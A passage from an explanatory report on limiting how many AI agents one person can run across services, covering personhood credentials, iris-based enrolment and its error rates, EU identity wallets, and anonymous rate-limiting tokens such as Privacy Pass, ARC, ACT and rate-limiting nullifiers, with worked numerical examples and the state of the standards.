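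The two figures give an average of about 88 agents per owner, but that average doesn't reliably show how many agents people were running. Gal Nagli of Wiz said that his agent had registered 500,000 accounts. If the 1.5 million include them, one person accounts for a third of the total, and the remaining million average about 59 per owner. Some of those may have had no owner on record, and Moltbook could not check whether a registered "agent" was an AI system. The count of owners is also uncertain, because one person could claim agents through several X accounts.

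The episode is therefore good evidence that an operator can learn very little about its number of users from registrations, but weak evidence about how many agents a typical person wants. A cap of ten agents per owner would have admitted at most 170,000 agents if the owner count was right. The cap would also have needed a rule for unclaimed agents, and it would have given people a reason to open more X accounts.

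### When the principal is an organisation

A company may have thousands of staff and tens of thousands of agents, and every agent can truthfully name the company as its principal. A per-person limit doesn't determine how much of a shared resource the company should get.

Suppose a firm with 5,000 employees and 40,000 agents joins the 99 individual customers of the booking service, which divides its 1,000 slots equally. If the service counts the firm as one party, the firm gets ten slots, the same as any individual. If the service counts employees, the firm gets about 981 and the other 99 customers share 19. If it counts agents, the others share two or three.

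Whether it is fairer to count a firm by its headcount or as a single party depends on what the slots are for. Headcount makes sense if the firm is booking a health check for each employee, but little sense if it is collecting prices from a website, which takes the same number of requests whether the firm employs 50 people or 5,000. An operator that counts each firm once has to consider subsidiaries, because a group with 30 registered companies could claim 30 quotas. Checks of company registration, such as Uzua's highest level of verification, establish that a company exists but not that it is independent of the other 29.

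Anonymity makes it harder to match limits to a firm's size. Under Rescorla and Barnes's scheme, a firm of two and a firm of 5,000 get the same limit if the same attester approves them under the same policy. The attester could sort firms by size and let sites set a higher limit for large ones. But few firms are very large, so those that need the highest limits would be easier to identify.

Firms usually need less anonymity than people do, and differences in wealth are less troubling between firms than between people. An operator could therefore identify firms openly and charge them for what they use, while giving each private person a free quota. It would then have to stop firms from using their employees' personal quotas. The firm in the example has 5,000 employees, so at ten slots each it could claim up to 50,000 free slots. This would be hard to detect if the personal credentials were anonymous,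 because each request would come from a real person who was within the limit.

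## Issuing one credential per person

A free quota for each private person works only if nobody can collect it twice. The body that checks applicants, called the issuer, can prevent this by giving each eligible person a single digital credential, which sites then accept instead of a name. The cryptography for using the credential anonymously is well developed, but finding out whether an applicant already has one is harder.

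### What the credential has to guarantee

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) define a personhood credential as a digital certificate showing that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who hasn't received one from it before. They require the issuer to aim to give each person only one credential, and to either make credentials expire or regularly check that the original holders still have them. They also require that holders be able to use their credentials under a different pseudonym at each site, without the sites or the issuer being able to link those pseudonyms, even by pooling their records.

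In Adler and colleagues' sketched design, the applicant's device creates a private key and a matching public key. The issuer checks the applicant, then adds the public key to a list. When the holder visits a site, the device uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has the private key for an entry on the list without revealing which entry. It also calculates a pseudonym from the credential and the site's identity. The pseudonym stays the same at that site, so the site can count the holder's bookings.

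Adler and colleagues claim that this allows per-person rate limits wherever one party can now pose as many people, as with ticket sales, free trials and computing credits. A site could allow, say, three unlinked accounts per credential, as long as it can count them. In the booking example, the customer with 900 agents would get ten slots.

The credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that a person is using it now. Adler and colleagues concede that a holder can verify an account and then hand it to an AI agent, and that the site may struggle to notice. It would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours. This matters on a dating site that bans agents, but much less for rationing, because an agent with its principal's credential can book only its principal's ten slots. Adler and colleagues worry more about services that let one credential verify any number of accounts. They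 expect these to lead to "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for bots. They also propose linking agents to their principal's credential, so that a site could see that several agents belong to one person without learning who that person is.

Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) formalize such requirements in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*. They specify ideal functionalities, which means they imagine a perfectly trustworthy party that does the job and require the real protocol to be as secure as that party. Their definitions cover resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts, and the paper gives efficient constructions that meet these definitions. The framework combines personhood credentials from trusted authorities with relationship credentials, which people issue to each other to record reputation and real-world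 dealings.

This framework relies on the authorities to issue each person only one credential. A proof can show that nobody can forge a credential, but not that the issuer never enrolled the same person twice, which depends on how the issuer checks for duplicates.

### Scanning irises

World, a project that the company Tools for Humanity initially developed, recognises people by their irises. According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* and WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, two chapters from a copy of its white paper, enrolment works like this:

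1. The applicant's phone creates a pair of keys.
2. The applicant looks into an Orb, a purpose-built camera, which turns images of the irises into strings of bits called iris codes.
3. A server compares the codes with those of everyone who enrolled earlier.
4. If it finds no match, the system adds the phone's public key to a list on a blockchain.

Codes from two eyes differ in about half their bits. The system treats two codes as a match when the share of bits that differ is below a chosen threshold.

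The method relies on the Orb and on whoever runs the comparison. Tools for Humanity says the Orb deletes all data after each check, and that the codes are now stored as protected fragments that computers can compare jointly. But outsiders can't easily confirm what a device does. Adler and colleagues point out that publishing the Orb's design, as World has done, makes it more transparent but doesn't fully establish that a given device is sound. A dishonest operator of any such system could also add keys that belong to nobody. Applicants can also cheat by presenting a fake or disguised eye. WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* acknowledges that false acceptances depend largely on how well the system detects this.

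### How often a biometric check is wrong

A biometric check can go wrong in two ways. It can match a newcomer with a stranger and turn away an honest applicant, or it can fail to recognise someone who has already enrolled and let them have a second credential. Suppose each comparison with a stranger produces a false match with probability f, and N people have enrolled. The newcomer avoids all N possible false matches with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, so the chance of a wrongful refusal is

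1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

The chance of wrongly flagging a new person as a duplicate is roughly Nf while Nf is small, where N is the number of people already enrolled and f is the chance of a false match in each comparison. This chance grows with every enrolment. The chance of missing a real duplicate doesn't, because someone enrolling a second time only has to avoid matching their own earlier record.

World had enrolled about 17.9 million people by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another chapter of the white paper, describes World's algorithm as close to a system with a false match rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per eye and a miss rate of 0.00014. The chapter is undated and the algorithm has probably changed since it was written, but the table assumes that these rates still hold and that errors in a person's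 two eyes are independent.

| Rule for declaring a duplicate | False match rate | Newcomer wrongly refused | Returning person missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eye, which matches | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 86% | 1 in 7,100 |
| Two eyes, at least one matches | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 98% | 1 in 51 million |
| Two eyes, both match | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 3,600 |

With either of the first two rules, the system would by now refuse nearly everyone. If it required both eyes to match, it would have wrongly refused only about two people in its whole history. At the same error rates, with eight billion people enrolled, it would wrongly refuse about one newcomer in 10,000, and roughly 390,000 people in total. Enrolling billions of people requires both eyes to match, according to the white paper as well.

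A stricter threshold could reduce that number. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, Daugman calculates a false match rate of about 10⁻²⁰ if both eyes have to match with at most 29 per cent of bits disagreeing. Even among 12 billion people, a single false match would be unlikely. His predictions for one eye agreed closely with measurements from 1.2 trillion comparisons by the US standards institute NIST. The two-eye figure is an extrapolation, since no test of that size could observe an event so rare. Daugman also reports that iris patterns vary less in some ethnic groups, so at a given threshold wrongful refusals would be more common in those groups.

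The figures for missed duplicates are less certain than those for false matches. In a 2018 evaluation, the most accurate algorithm that NIST tested missed 0.57 per cent of true matches, about 40 times World's assumed rate, even at a looser setting that allowed more false matches. If both eyes must match, the system would miss about one duplicate in 88. Assuming each attempt is independent, a cheat would need about 60 visits to an Orb for an even chance of a second credential, compared with about 2,500 at the rate in the table. Either number is a lot of trouble for one extra quota, especially when a phone verification costs ten cents. These figures would not apply to someone with a disguise that reliably defeats the camera.

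### State identity records

A state that registers its residents has already done much of this work. Under an EU regulation, every member state must offer residents a free digital wallet, an app that holds their person identification data (PID), a signed digital record of identity. Porcelli notes that the PID must be unique within the member state. An issuer of personhood credentials could request the PID from the wallet, verify the signature and check whether that person has enrolled before.

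Looking up an exact record has no false match rate, so it works as well for 100 million people as for 100. The issuer also doesn't have to know which credential a person received. Adler and colleagues suggest that the issuer record only that an ID number has been used.

This approach relies on the state to keep an accurate register and not to invent residents. An issuer that accepts ordinary documents also has to detect fakes. Software can verify the signed data on the chip in many passports, but AI can now produce a convincing photo of someone holding a driving licence. The PID is unique only within each member state, so a person who managed to get one from each of two states could enrol twice.

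A more immediate problem is that an issuer can't yet rely on the wallet to show anonymously that an applicant is unique, even though the state has a unique record of each resident. The wallet can generate a pseudonym for each party that asks, which would let an issuer recognise returning applicants without storing their identity. But Porcelli points out that users can hold several pseudonyms with the same party and delete them, so someone who has already enrolled can come back under a new one. The issuer could try to recognise the PID itself, but that stops working if the wallet holds many copies and presents each only once, which it may do to protect privacy. The wallet's designers have kept a limit on pseudonyms as a requirement, but the current version doesn't support it.

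### Vouching by acquaintances

Groups that don't want to depend on a state or a scanner can ask members to identify each other. SybilGuard, a 2006 scheme for peer-to-peer networks, relied on the structure of a social network. A cheat can create thousands of false accounts and link them to each other, but must win honest people's trust one at a time to link to them. The false accounts therefore form a cluster with few connections to everyone else. Each participant traces a path along the network's links and accepts a newcomer whose path crosses their own. Few paths lead out of the false cluster, which limits how many of its accounts honest participants accept.

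That limit rises with each honest person the cheat persuades, so it doesn't restrict each person to one account. Adler and colleagues consider vouching strong evidence that a person exists but weak evidence that they haven't already enrolled. Someone whose colleagues and chess club don't know each other could have each group vouch for a different account. The system also needs some initial members whom everyone trusts, and they have to qualify by another method.

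Proof of Humanity, a project on the Ethereum blockchain, adds a public check. According to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023), an applicant uploads a video of themselves and an existing member vouches for them. Others can then challenge the application during a waiting period, on the grounds that the applicant isn't human or already has an account. The system therefore relies on its members to spot duplicates.

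Biometric errors make this more difficult as membership grows. Daugman gives a false match rate of one in 1,000 as a good benchmark for face recognition. At that rate, if everyone in a group of 38 is compared with everyone else, at least one false match is more likely than not. Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, so software that compared a new face with all of them would wrongly flag about 17, and people would have to examine each match. Video is also weaker evidence than it used to be because AI can generate footage of a person who doesn't exist, so the check depends more on the member who vouches.

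Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, see a political reason to accept these difficulties. Systems that rely on certified documents get their legitimacy from national ID offices and similar institutions, which leaves open who checks those institutions. Protocols in which people vouch for, vote on or interpret each other's claims are meant to solve this problem without such an institution, but a careless or corrupt group of members can let in false accounts.

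### Gathering everyone at the same time

Another way to prevent duplicates relies on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Bryan Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) examines pseudonym parties, in-person events that anyone may attend without showing identification. The organisers close the doors at a set time, and each person receives one credential on the way out that lasts until the next event. The organisers don't have to compare attendees with anyone or keep a database of them.

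If the events take place at several venues, they have to be timed so that nobody can attend more than one. Two halls in one city have to close their doors at nearly the same time, while venues on different continents can do so a few hours apart. The method also requires trusting the organisers at every venue. If one of them hands out 500 extra credentials, every site that accepts the scheme is affected, so independent observers have to count the attendees.

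Ford argues that proof of personhood should be inclusive, equal, secure and private. Pseudonym parties do well on equality because each person has only one body, however rich they are, and on privacy because nobody has to give a name. But people who are ill, at work or far from a venue have to wait for the next event.

Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019, replaced the in-person gathering with a short online test that all participants take at the same time. They solve puzzles such as choosing which of two orderings of the same pictures tells a sensible story. If the test keeps one person busy for the whole period, that person can't also pass it for a second account. Participants have to retake the test regularly to keep their status.

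Douceur's condition of simultaneous testing requires everyone to be tested at the same time, but it fails if one person can take the test many times at once. A principal whose agents can solve the puzzles can have 900 of them take the test in the same two minutes. Porcelli notes that an adaptive solver can recover from each new defence within months, so image puzzles are a poor basis for a limit. The test also doesn't show who controls an account afterwards. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024) reports that participants in Idena, which uses this kind of test, were soon giving others access to their keys for payment.

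Developers are still trying to combine these methods. *How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works* (Thiolliere, 2026) describes an experimental system for the Polkadot blockchain. People establish that they are unique through a recurring game of social recognition, then prove it without revealing who they are.

### What happens with several issuers

Each issuer can prevent duplicates only among its own credentials. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes personhood credentials that companies, universities or communities issue to unique people within their own ecosystem. Someone who studies at one university and works for another could hold a credential from each.

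Suppose the booking service accepts three issuers, and 20 of its 100 customers get a credential from all three while the other 80 have one each. If the service divides its 1,000 slots equally among the 140 credentials, each credential gets about seven slots, so the 20 customers get about 21 each. This is unfair, but far less so than when one customer took 900. The number of accepted issuers and their quotas still limit each person's share.

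Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer could exclude people from every site and applicants would have to accept its methods. They suggest two ways to limit how many people get credentials from more than one issuer. A site could accept issuers that serve different populations, such as two states that each require residence. Issuers that rely on the same ID card could also check privately whether an applicant has already used it with another issuer. This check doesn't work between an issuer that scans irises and one that reads passports, because they have no common record to compare. Requiring both an iris scan and a passport would remove the choice that several issuers are supposed to provide.

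### Loss, renewal and death

Someone who loses their phone needs a new credential, and the issuer has to cancel the old one or the person will have two. An issuer that kept no link between people and credentials can't tell which one to cancel. Keeping a link would solve this but require storing more about each person. World's white paper describes associating each public key with an iris code, so a repeat scan could in principle identify the key to replace. Adler and colleagues also mention backup codes, security questions and hardware tokens.

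An issuer that stores no link between people and their credentials can limit duplicates with short expiry dates. If credentials last a year and the issuer replaces lost ones on request, a cheat who reports a loss every month has 12 valid credentials by the end of the year. If they last a month and the issuer never replaces one early, the cheat has only one at a time, but an honest person who loses a phone on the second day of the month has to wait four weeks for a new credential.

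Replacing a lost credential can reset a person's quota, even if the issuer cancels the old one. If the per-site pseudonym depends on the credential, a new credential produces a new pseudonym, so a customer could book ten slots, report a loss and book ten more. The issuer could prevent this by deriving the new credential from the same secret, if the person kept a backup of it, or by activating replacements only when the next epoch begins.

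A credential can also stay valid after its holder dies. A state normally learns of a death and can revoke the PID, but an issuer that scanned someone's iris once may never find out, and a relative with the phone could keep using the quota. At an assumed death rate of eight per 1,000 a year, about 143,000 of World's 17.9 million holders would die each year, or fewer if they are younger than average. Even if every credential expired after a year, about 72,000 dead people's credentials would be valid at any time. Pseudonym parties and Idena's test limit this problem because people must take part again to renew their credentials, although an agent could take an online test for someone who has died.

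### Who could use one in late 2026

World is the largest of these systems that does its own enrolment. Adler and colleagues cite six million sign-ups in July 2024, and enrolment had roughly tripled to 17.9 million by April 2026, but that is still only about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. If the booking service's 100 customers were a random sample of humanity, there would be about an 80 per cent chance that none of them had enrolled. The number of people who have World's app overstates enrolment. Biometric Update reported nearly 40 million users in February 2026 but just over 17 million verified humans. World's reach also depends on regulators. DL News reports that Thailand ordered it to suspend operations there in November 2025.

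Businesses are beginning to use World for rationing. Axios reports that World is launching a tool that lets artists reserve concert tickets for verified people. Companies that accept World's credential choose what level of verification to require, so a company that wants a per-person limit must choose a level that checks for duplicates.

The EU wallet could reach far more people, but member states have until December 2026 to provide it. From 24 December, EU rules will require any party that asks a wallet for data to register first. There is a way to prove possession of a PID without making the holder traceable, and it takes less than a second on a phone. However, Porcelli found that the EU's reference wallet app doesn't enable it, and that the published method still discloses at least one attribute of the holder.

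## Anonymous tokens that enforce a count

A site that accepts one credential per person still has to count how often each person uses theirs. If the credential yields a per-site pseudonym, the site can keep an ordinary counter for each pseudonym, but it can also link everything the holder does there. Anonymous tokens let a site enforce a limit of ten bookings per customer without being able to tell whether two bookings came from the same customer.

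### Blind signatures

A blind signature lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. Privacy Pass, a protocol built on this idea, dates from 2018, when its purpose was to spare users of Tor from Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs, according to Mozilla. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the client is the user's own software, such as a browser or an agent:

1. The client picks a long random number k, called the nullifier.
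2. It blinds k by combining it with a second random number, and sends the result to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that this user may have another token, and signs the blinded number.
4. The client removes the blinding, which leaves it with the issuer's signature σ on k. The pair (k, σ) is the token.
5. The client sends the token along with a request. The site checks the signature and looks for k in its list of used nullifiers. If σ is valid and k is new, the site serves the request and adds k to the list.

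One version uses RSA signatures. The issuer publishes a modulus n and an exponent e, and keeps another exponent d secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power d and taking the remainder after division by n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder again, which should give the original number.

With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the client picks k = 5 and blinds it with 2 by calculating 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power, which leaves 28. The client divides by 2, so its signature on 5 is 14. The site calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, matching k.

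The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. Comparing records doesn't help them link the two pairs, because other tokens could have produced the same 7. For example, a client that picked k = 2 and blinded it with 26 would also have sent 7. In real tokens, the numbers have about 600 digits and k is scrambled before signing.

The limit is the number of tokens the issuer gives each user, which would be ten a month for the booking service. Cloudflare suggests that AI platforms could control the supply for agents. A customer would log in to the platform, which might allow 100 tokens an hour, and a platform that allowed too many would risk losing the issuer's trust. The site can't correct this with its own limit because N tokens from one client look the same as N tokens from N clients, according to the slides for IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*.

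According to Mozilla, Apple uses Privacy Pass for its Private Relay and Private Cloud Compute services, Chrome uses it to hide users' network addresses, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. In each case, a few parties agreed in advance who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

### Where plain tokens fall short

Cloudflare gives three reasons why these tokens are a poor fit for limiting agents. One is that the amount of data exchanged to issue them grows with their number. For each RSA token, the client sends 256 bytes and the issuer returns 256, so a thousand tokens take about 500 kilobytes before the client makes its first request.

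Clients also can't tie a token to a site after receiving it. If a client spent the same token at two sites, the sites could use it to link the visits. An issuer that wants to allow each person ten bookings at each of 20 sites has to issue 200 tokens per person, and if every site accepts every token, one person can spend all 200 at the same site. The issuer could make separate tokens for each site, but clients would then have to reveal which sites they plan to visit.

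The third problem is that nobody can revoke a token. A site that detects an attack can refuse the current request, but it can't recognise the attacker's remaining tokens, which stay valid for as long as the issuer's key does. For the same reason, honest customers can stockpile tokens unless the issuer changes its key every month or puts an expiry date in each token. An extension for expiry dates reached the working group's final round of comments in July 2026, according to IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026).

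### One credential, N uses at every site

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) address the first two problems. The client contacts the issuer once and receives a credential containing a secret number m, which the issuer certifies without seeing. The client can then use the credential up to N times at each site, in any order or all at once.

Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify how the client calculates a tag for each use:

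tag = T / (m + i).

Here T is a public value derived from a context, such as the site's name, and i is a counter that runs from 0 to N − 1. The client sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that m belongs to a certified credential and that i is within the limit. The site checks the proof and refuses any tag it has seen before.

Suppose m = 3 and N = 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. Dividing by 3 then means multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. At a site with T = 5, the first tag is 9, the remainder of 5 × 4 = 20.

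| Site | First use (i = 0) | Second use (i = 1) | Third use (i = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with T = 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| B, with T = 7 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

For a fourth use at site A, the client would have to repeat a value of i and therefore a tag. The site would refuse the request and learn that the same client had sent the earlier one. Site B's tags are different, so the two sites can't match them. With numbers this small, anyone can work backwards to m, but the real scheme uses points on an elliptic curve, where no ordinary computer can do this in practice. If the context includes both the site and the month, the tags change and the same credential yields a new quota every month.

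Early versions of ARC showed the site the counter i. This leaked a little information, because two requests with the same counter but different tags had to come from different credentials. Cathie Yun, one of ARC's designers, described the flaw and a planned fix in a mailing-list message that Jackson (2025) quotes in his reply. The 2026 version hides the counter.

A principal can share one ARC credential among many agents by giving each agent its own values of i, which is the split budget described earlier. If two agents mistakenly use the same value at the same site, the site refuses the second request and can link it to the first.

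ARC doesn't solve the problem of revocation. Cloudflare notes that a malicious user can always make N requests at any site that accepts the credential.

### A hidden balance

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) replace the fixed number of uses with a balance hidden from the server. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a cycle of spending and refunding. For example, a client with a token worth 15 credits might spend three of them on a request.

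1. The client reveals the token's nullifier and the price. It proves that the issuer signed a token with this nullifier and that the token's balance is at least three.
2. The server checks the proof, makes sure the nullifier is new and records it.
3. The server signs a new token with a balance of 12 and a fresh nullifier, without seeing either.

The client can't prove that it has enough credits just by subtracting the price, because the cryptographic arithmetic wraps around. In arithmetic modulo 101, a client that had five credits and spent eight would be left with −3, which is the same as 98, so an overdrawn balance would look like a large one. The client therefore has to prove that the remainder lies in a permitted range, without revealing the remainder itself. ACT does this with binary digits. Four digits can represent the numbers from 0 to 15, and 12 is 1100:

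12 = 1 × 8 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 2 + 0 × 1.

For each digit, the client sends a commitment, a number that fixes the digit without revealing it. In this small example, the commitment to a value v is 3v + 7r modulo 101, where r is a random number the client keeps secret.

| Place value | Digit v (secret) | Random r (secret) | Commitment sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 38 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 63 |
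| 1 | 0 | 4 | 28 |

The server multiplies each commitment by its place value and adds the results:

8 × 38 + 4 × 17 + 2 × 63 + 1 × 28 = 526,

which leaves 21. It then compares this with the old balance. The commitment to 15, with r = 70, is 3 × 15 + 7 × 70 = 535, which leaves 30. Taking off the price of three credits means subtracting 3 × 3 = 9, which also gives 21. So the digits add up to the old balance minus the price, although the server knows neither number. The random numbers in this example make the two results match exactly. In ACT they differ, and the client proves that both results hide the same amount.

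The client must also prove that each commitment hides either 0 or 1, without revealing which. This stops the overdrawn client, because its digits would have to add up to 98 and four binary digits can't exceed 15. The proof gets longer with each digit. It takes 1,728 bytes for balances up to 1,023 and 3,008 bytes for balances up to about a million, by Schlesinger and Katz's formula.

The server can return part of what the client has just spent. This suits a company that hosts AI models, because it can't know in advance what an answer will cost. The client could spend 5,000 credits up front, and if the answer cost 1,200, the server would return 3,800. The exchange reveals these amounts to the server, but not the client's balance.

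### Withholding the next token

ACT also lets a site cut off a misbehaving client, because each request depends on a refund from the one before. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) notes that a site can do this by withholding the refund. The client then loses its remaining balance and has no cryptographic way to recover it, so it has to trust the site not to withhold refunds unfairly.

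The same dependence means that a client can make only one spend from a token at a time. If 900 agents share one ACT token and each request takes half a second, they need seven and a half minutes to make one request each. Schlesinger and Meunier consider this an advantage because it makes sharing a credential less useful. It would be a nuisance for a principal whose agents have a legitimate reason to work in parallel.

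Cloudflare proposes combining the two schemes. Each client would get an ARC credential that works once per site. On a client's first visit, the site would accept the ARC credential and give the client an ACT token with a starting balance. The site would deduct little or nothing for ordinary requests and much more for suspicious ones. If the site withheld a refund after an attack, the attacker couldn't get a new token, because its ARC credential would produce the same tag. The site could therefore ban a client without knowing who it was, and other sites could keep serving it.

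A site needs the issuer's private key to check an ARC or ACT credential, and anyone with that key can also issue credentials. Cloudflare could issue credentials for the websites it protects, but a state couldn't safely give its key to every booking service. Schlesinger and Katz describe a variant, included in a February 2026 working version of ACT, that lets anyone check a spending proof. The issuer would presumably still have to sign each refund.

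### What each scheme costs to run

In October 2025, Cloudflare published measurements of RSA tokens, ARC, ACT and VOPRF, a faster kind of plain token that only someone with the issuer's private key can check. The table shows what it takes to issue enough for 1,000 uses. The RSA figure is Cloudflare's figure for a single token multiplied by 1,000. The last row gives the total for issuing and for checking all 1,000 uses.

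| | RSA tokens | VOPRF tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue | 2,690 ms | 99 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Data exchanged to issue | 512 KB | 64 KB | 0.7 KB | 0.3 KB |
| Server time per use | 0.04 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
| Data exchanged per use | 300 bytes | 96 bytes | 288 bytes | 2,008 bytes |
| Total server time | 2,727 ms | 156 ms | 741 ms | 1,785 ms |

Issuing one ARC credential took about a seventieth of the time needed to issue 1,000 VOPRF tokens, but checking each use took about 13 times as long as checking a VOPRF token. Overall, VOPRF tokens required less server computation than ARC, while RSA tokens required more than three times as much as ARC. Cloudflare's conclusion that plain tokens require less computation therefore holds only for the VOPRF tokens.

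The comparison also assumes that clients use their whole allowance. A server that issues 1,000 VOPRF tokens does the work of issuing all of them even if the client spends only 20. On these figures, ARC takes less work than VOPRF if clients make fewer than about 143 of their 1,000 permitted requests on average. Average use could easily be below that level for operators who set their limits well above normal use, as NIH and Anthropic do.

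The ARC measurements were made before the protocol hid the counter, which requires a range proof much like ACT's. By Yun and colleagues' formula, a client with a limit of 1,000 must now send 1,632 bytes per use instead of 288, if the numbers are the same size as in Cloudflare's test. The extra proof also takes time to check, so ARC probably starts losing to VOPRF before 143 requests.

A booking service could easily meet these requirements. Even with ACT, a server that checked one request at a time could handle about 560 a second. It must also store a 32-byte nullifier for each request, which comes to 32 megabytes per million requests. Schlesinger and Katz require the server to check and record each nullifier in a single step, because otherwise a client could spend the same token several times at once. A server that loses its records will also accept spent tokens again.

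### The rate-limiting nullifier

ARC and ACT rely on a server that checks every use as it happens. A peer-to-peer network has no such server, so a spammer could send a different message through each of 100 participants before any of them compared records. Developers in the Ethereum community designed the rate-limiting nullifier (RLN) for anonymous messaging in these networks. Members can still send too many messages, but doing so exposes their secret key.

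Each member has a secret number and registers a scrambled version of it on a shared list, often with a deposit. In every epoch, the member's software calculates a new slope from the secret and the date. The secret and the slope define a straight line:

y = secret + slope × x.

When the member sends a message, the software turns the text into a number x and reveals the point (x, y) on the line. It also sends a nullifier, which is the same for all of that member's messages in the epoch, and a zero-knowledge proof that the secret is on the list and the point is on the correct line.

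Suppose the secret is 42, this epoch's slope is 15 and the arithmetic is modulo 101. A message with x = 3 reveals y = 42 + 15 × 3 = 87. This point alone doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through it can start from any value between 0 and 100. If the member sends a second message in the same epoch, with x = 5, it reveals y = 42 + 15 × 5 = 117, which is 16 modulo 101.

Anyone who sees both messages can see that they share a nullifier and draw the line through the two points. The slope is (16 − 87) / (5 − 3) = −71/2. Since −71 is the same as 30 modulo 101, the slope is 15, and the secret is 87 − 15 × 3 = 42. The member can safely send one message in this epoch and another in the next, because the two points are on different lines. Sending the same message twice is also safe, because it reveals the same point.

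To allow n messages per epoch, the designers can replace the line with a curve of degree n, which takes n + 1 points to determine. For a limit of two messages, the curve might be

y = 42 + 15x + 7x².

Messages with x = 1, 2 and 3 reveal 64, 100 and 49, again modulo 101. Many curves of this kind pass through the first two points, but only one passes through all three. For these values of x, the secret is

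3 × 64 − 3 × 100 + 49 = −59,

which is the same as 42.

However, the curve gives all of a member's permitted messages the same nullifier, so anyone can tell that they came from one person. A later version of RLN numbers the messages instead, much as ARC does with its counter, and gives each number its own line and nullifier. Nobody can link the messages of a member who stays within the limit. Using a number twice puts two points on one line, which exposes the member's secret.

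Once the secret is exposed, the network can remove the member from the list, and whoever noticed the violation can claim the deposit. This deters violations only if losing the identity costs more than the extra messages are worth. A spammer might send 1,000 messages in the few seconds before anyone compares them, which is well worth it if a new identity costs a dollar.

If the identity is the only one a person can get, the penalty is much harsher, perhaps too harsh. A principal whose two agents accidentally used the same message number would lose the credential, whereas ARC would only refuse one of the requests. For a booking service with a central server, refusing the eleventh request is better.

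### Ten uses per credential

All these schemes guarantee that nobody can get more than N uses of one credential accepted per epoch without detection. In ARC and ACT the server refuses the extra use, and in RLN the extra use exposes the user. The guarantee holds however many agents share the credential, as long as the underlying mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe and the servers keep their records intact.

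Limiting each person to one credential still depends on the issuer, because the mathematics can't show that the limit has been kept. A customer with 90 credentials, each good for ten bookings, can book 900 slots with a valid proof for every one.

Anonymity also makes extra credentials harder to find. Anthropic detected fraudulent accounts by comparing them, but a site that receives unlinkable tokens has no accounts to compare. It might still notice requests coming from one network address or arriving in a suspicious pattern, since the tokens don't hide either.

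Schlesinger and Katz also describe a convenient way to transfer an ACT token. The holder spends zero credits to get a new token with the same balance, which the recipient can use without anyone being able to link it to the original. The total number of credits stays the same, so the limit per credential still holds, but such transfers could help someone collect other people's quotas.

### The state of the standards

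Only plain tokens have a finished standard, the basic Privacy Pass protocols, which the IETF published in June 2024. *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts* lists a February 2026 version of a draft for issuing these tokens in batches. Batching would reduce the number of exchanges between client and issuer.

The Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC on October 22, 2025, on the condition that cryptographers review it before the group completed its final round of comments, according to IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The group stopped work on ARC on July 22, 2026. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), it stopped because it hadn't found an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable if someone had a quantum computer. That draft and Yun and colleagues' companion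 draft on the cryptography both expired on September 3.

In the small example with m = 3, dividing site A's value of 5 by its tags gives 3, 4 and 5, and dividing site B's value of 7 by its tags gives the same three numbers. Anyone who can do this division can tell that the same client visited both sites. Today's computers can't do it with real tags, but a large quantum computer could. An organisation that saved the tags now could link people's visits many years later.

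The working group looked for a repair, and slides from a 2026 IETF meeting describe a version that preserves the scheme's privacy. However, the computation it needs grows in proportion to N, so it is unsuitable for high limits, and it lacked a complete security analysis. The slides suggest using it only once per site, to start a chain of ACT tokens, which is similar to Cloudflare's combination of the two schemes.

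ACT has an advantage here because its unlinkability doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard. Schlesinger and Katz say that a quantum computer could break the protocol's security but not its users' privacy. Weak security is less serious than weak privacy in this case, because an issuer could switch to another scheme before anyone has a quantum computer that can forge credits.

However, ACT is further from being a standard than ARC was. Its two drafts from February 2026 were individual proposals that the working group had not adopted, and both were due to expire on August 17, 2026. Mozilla's PACT uses ACT, so it depends on a protocol that could still change.

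## Three proposals for limiting agents per person across many sites

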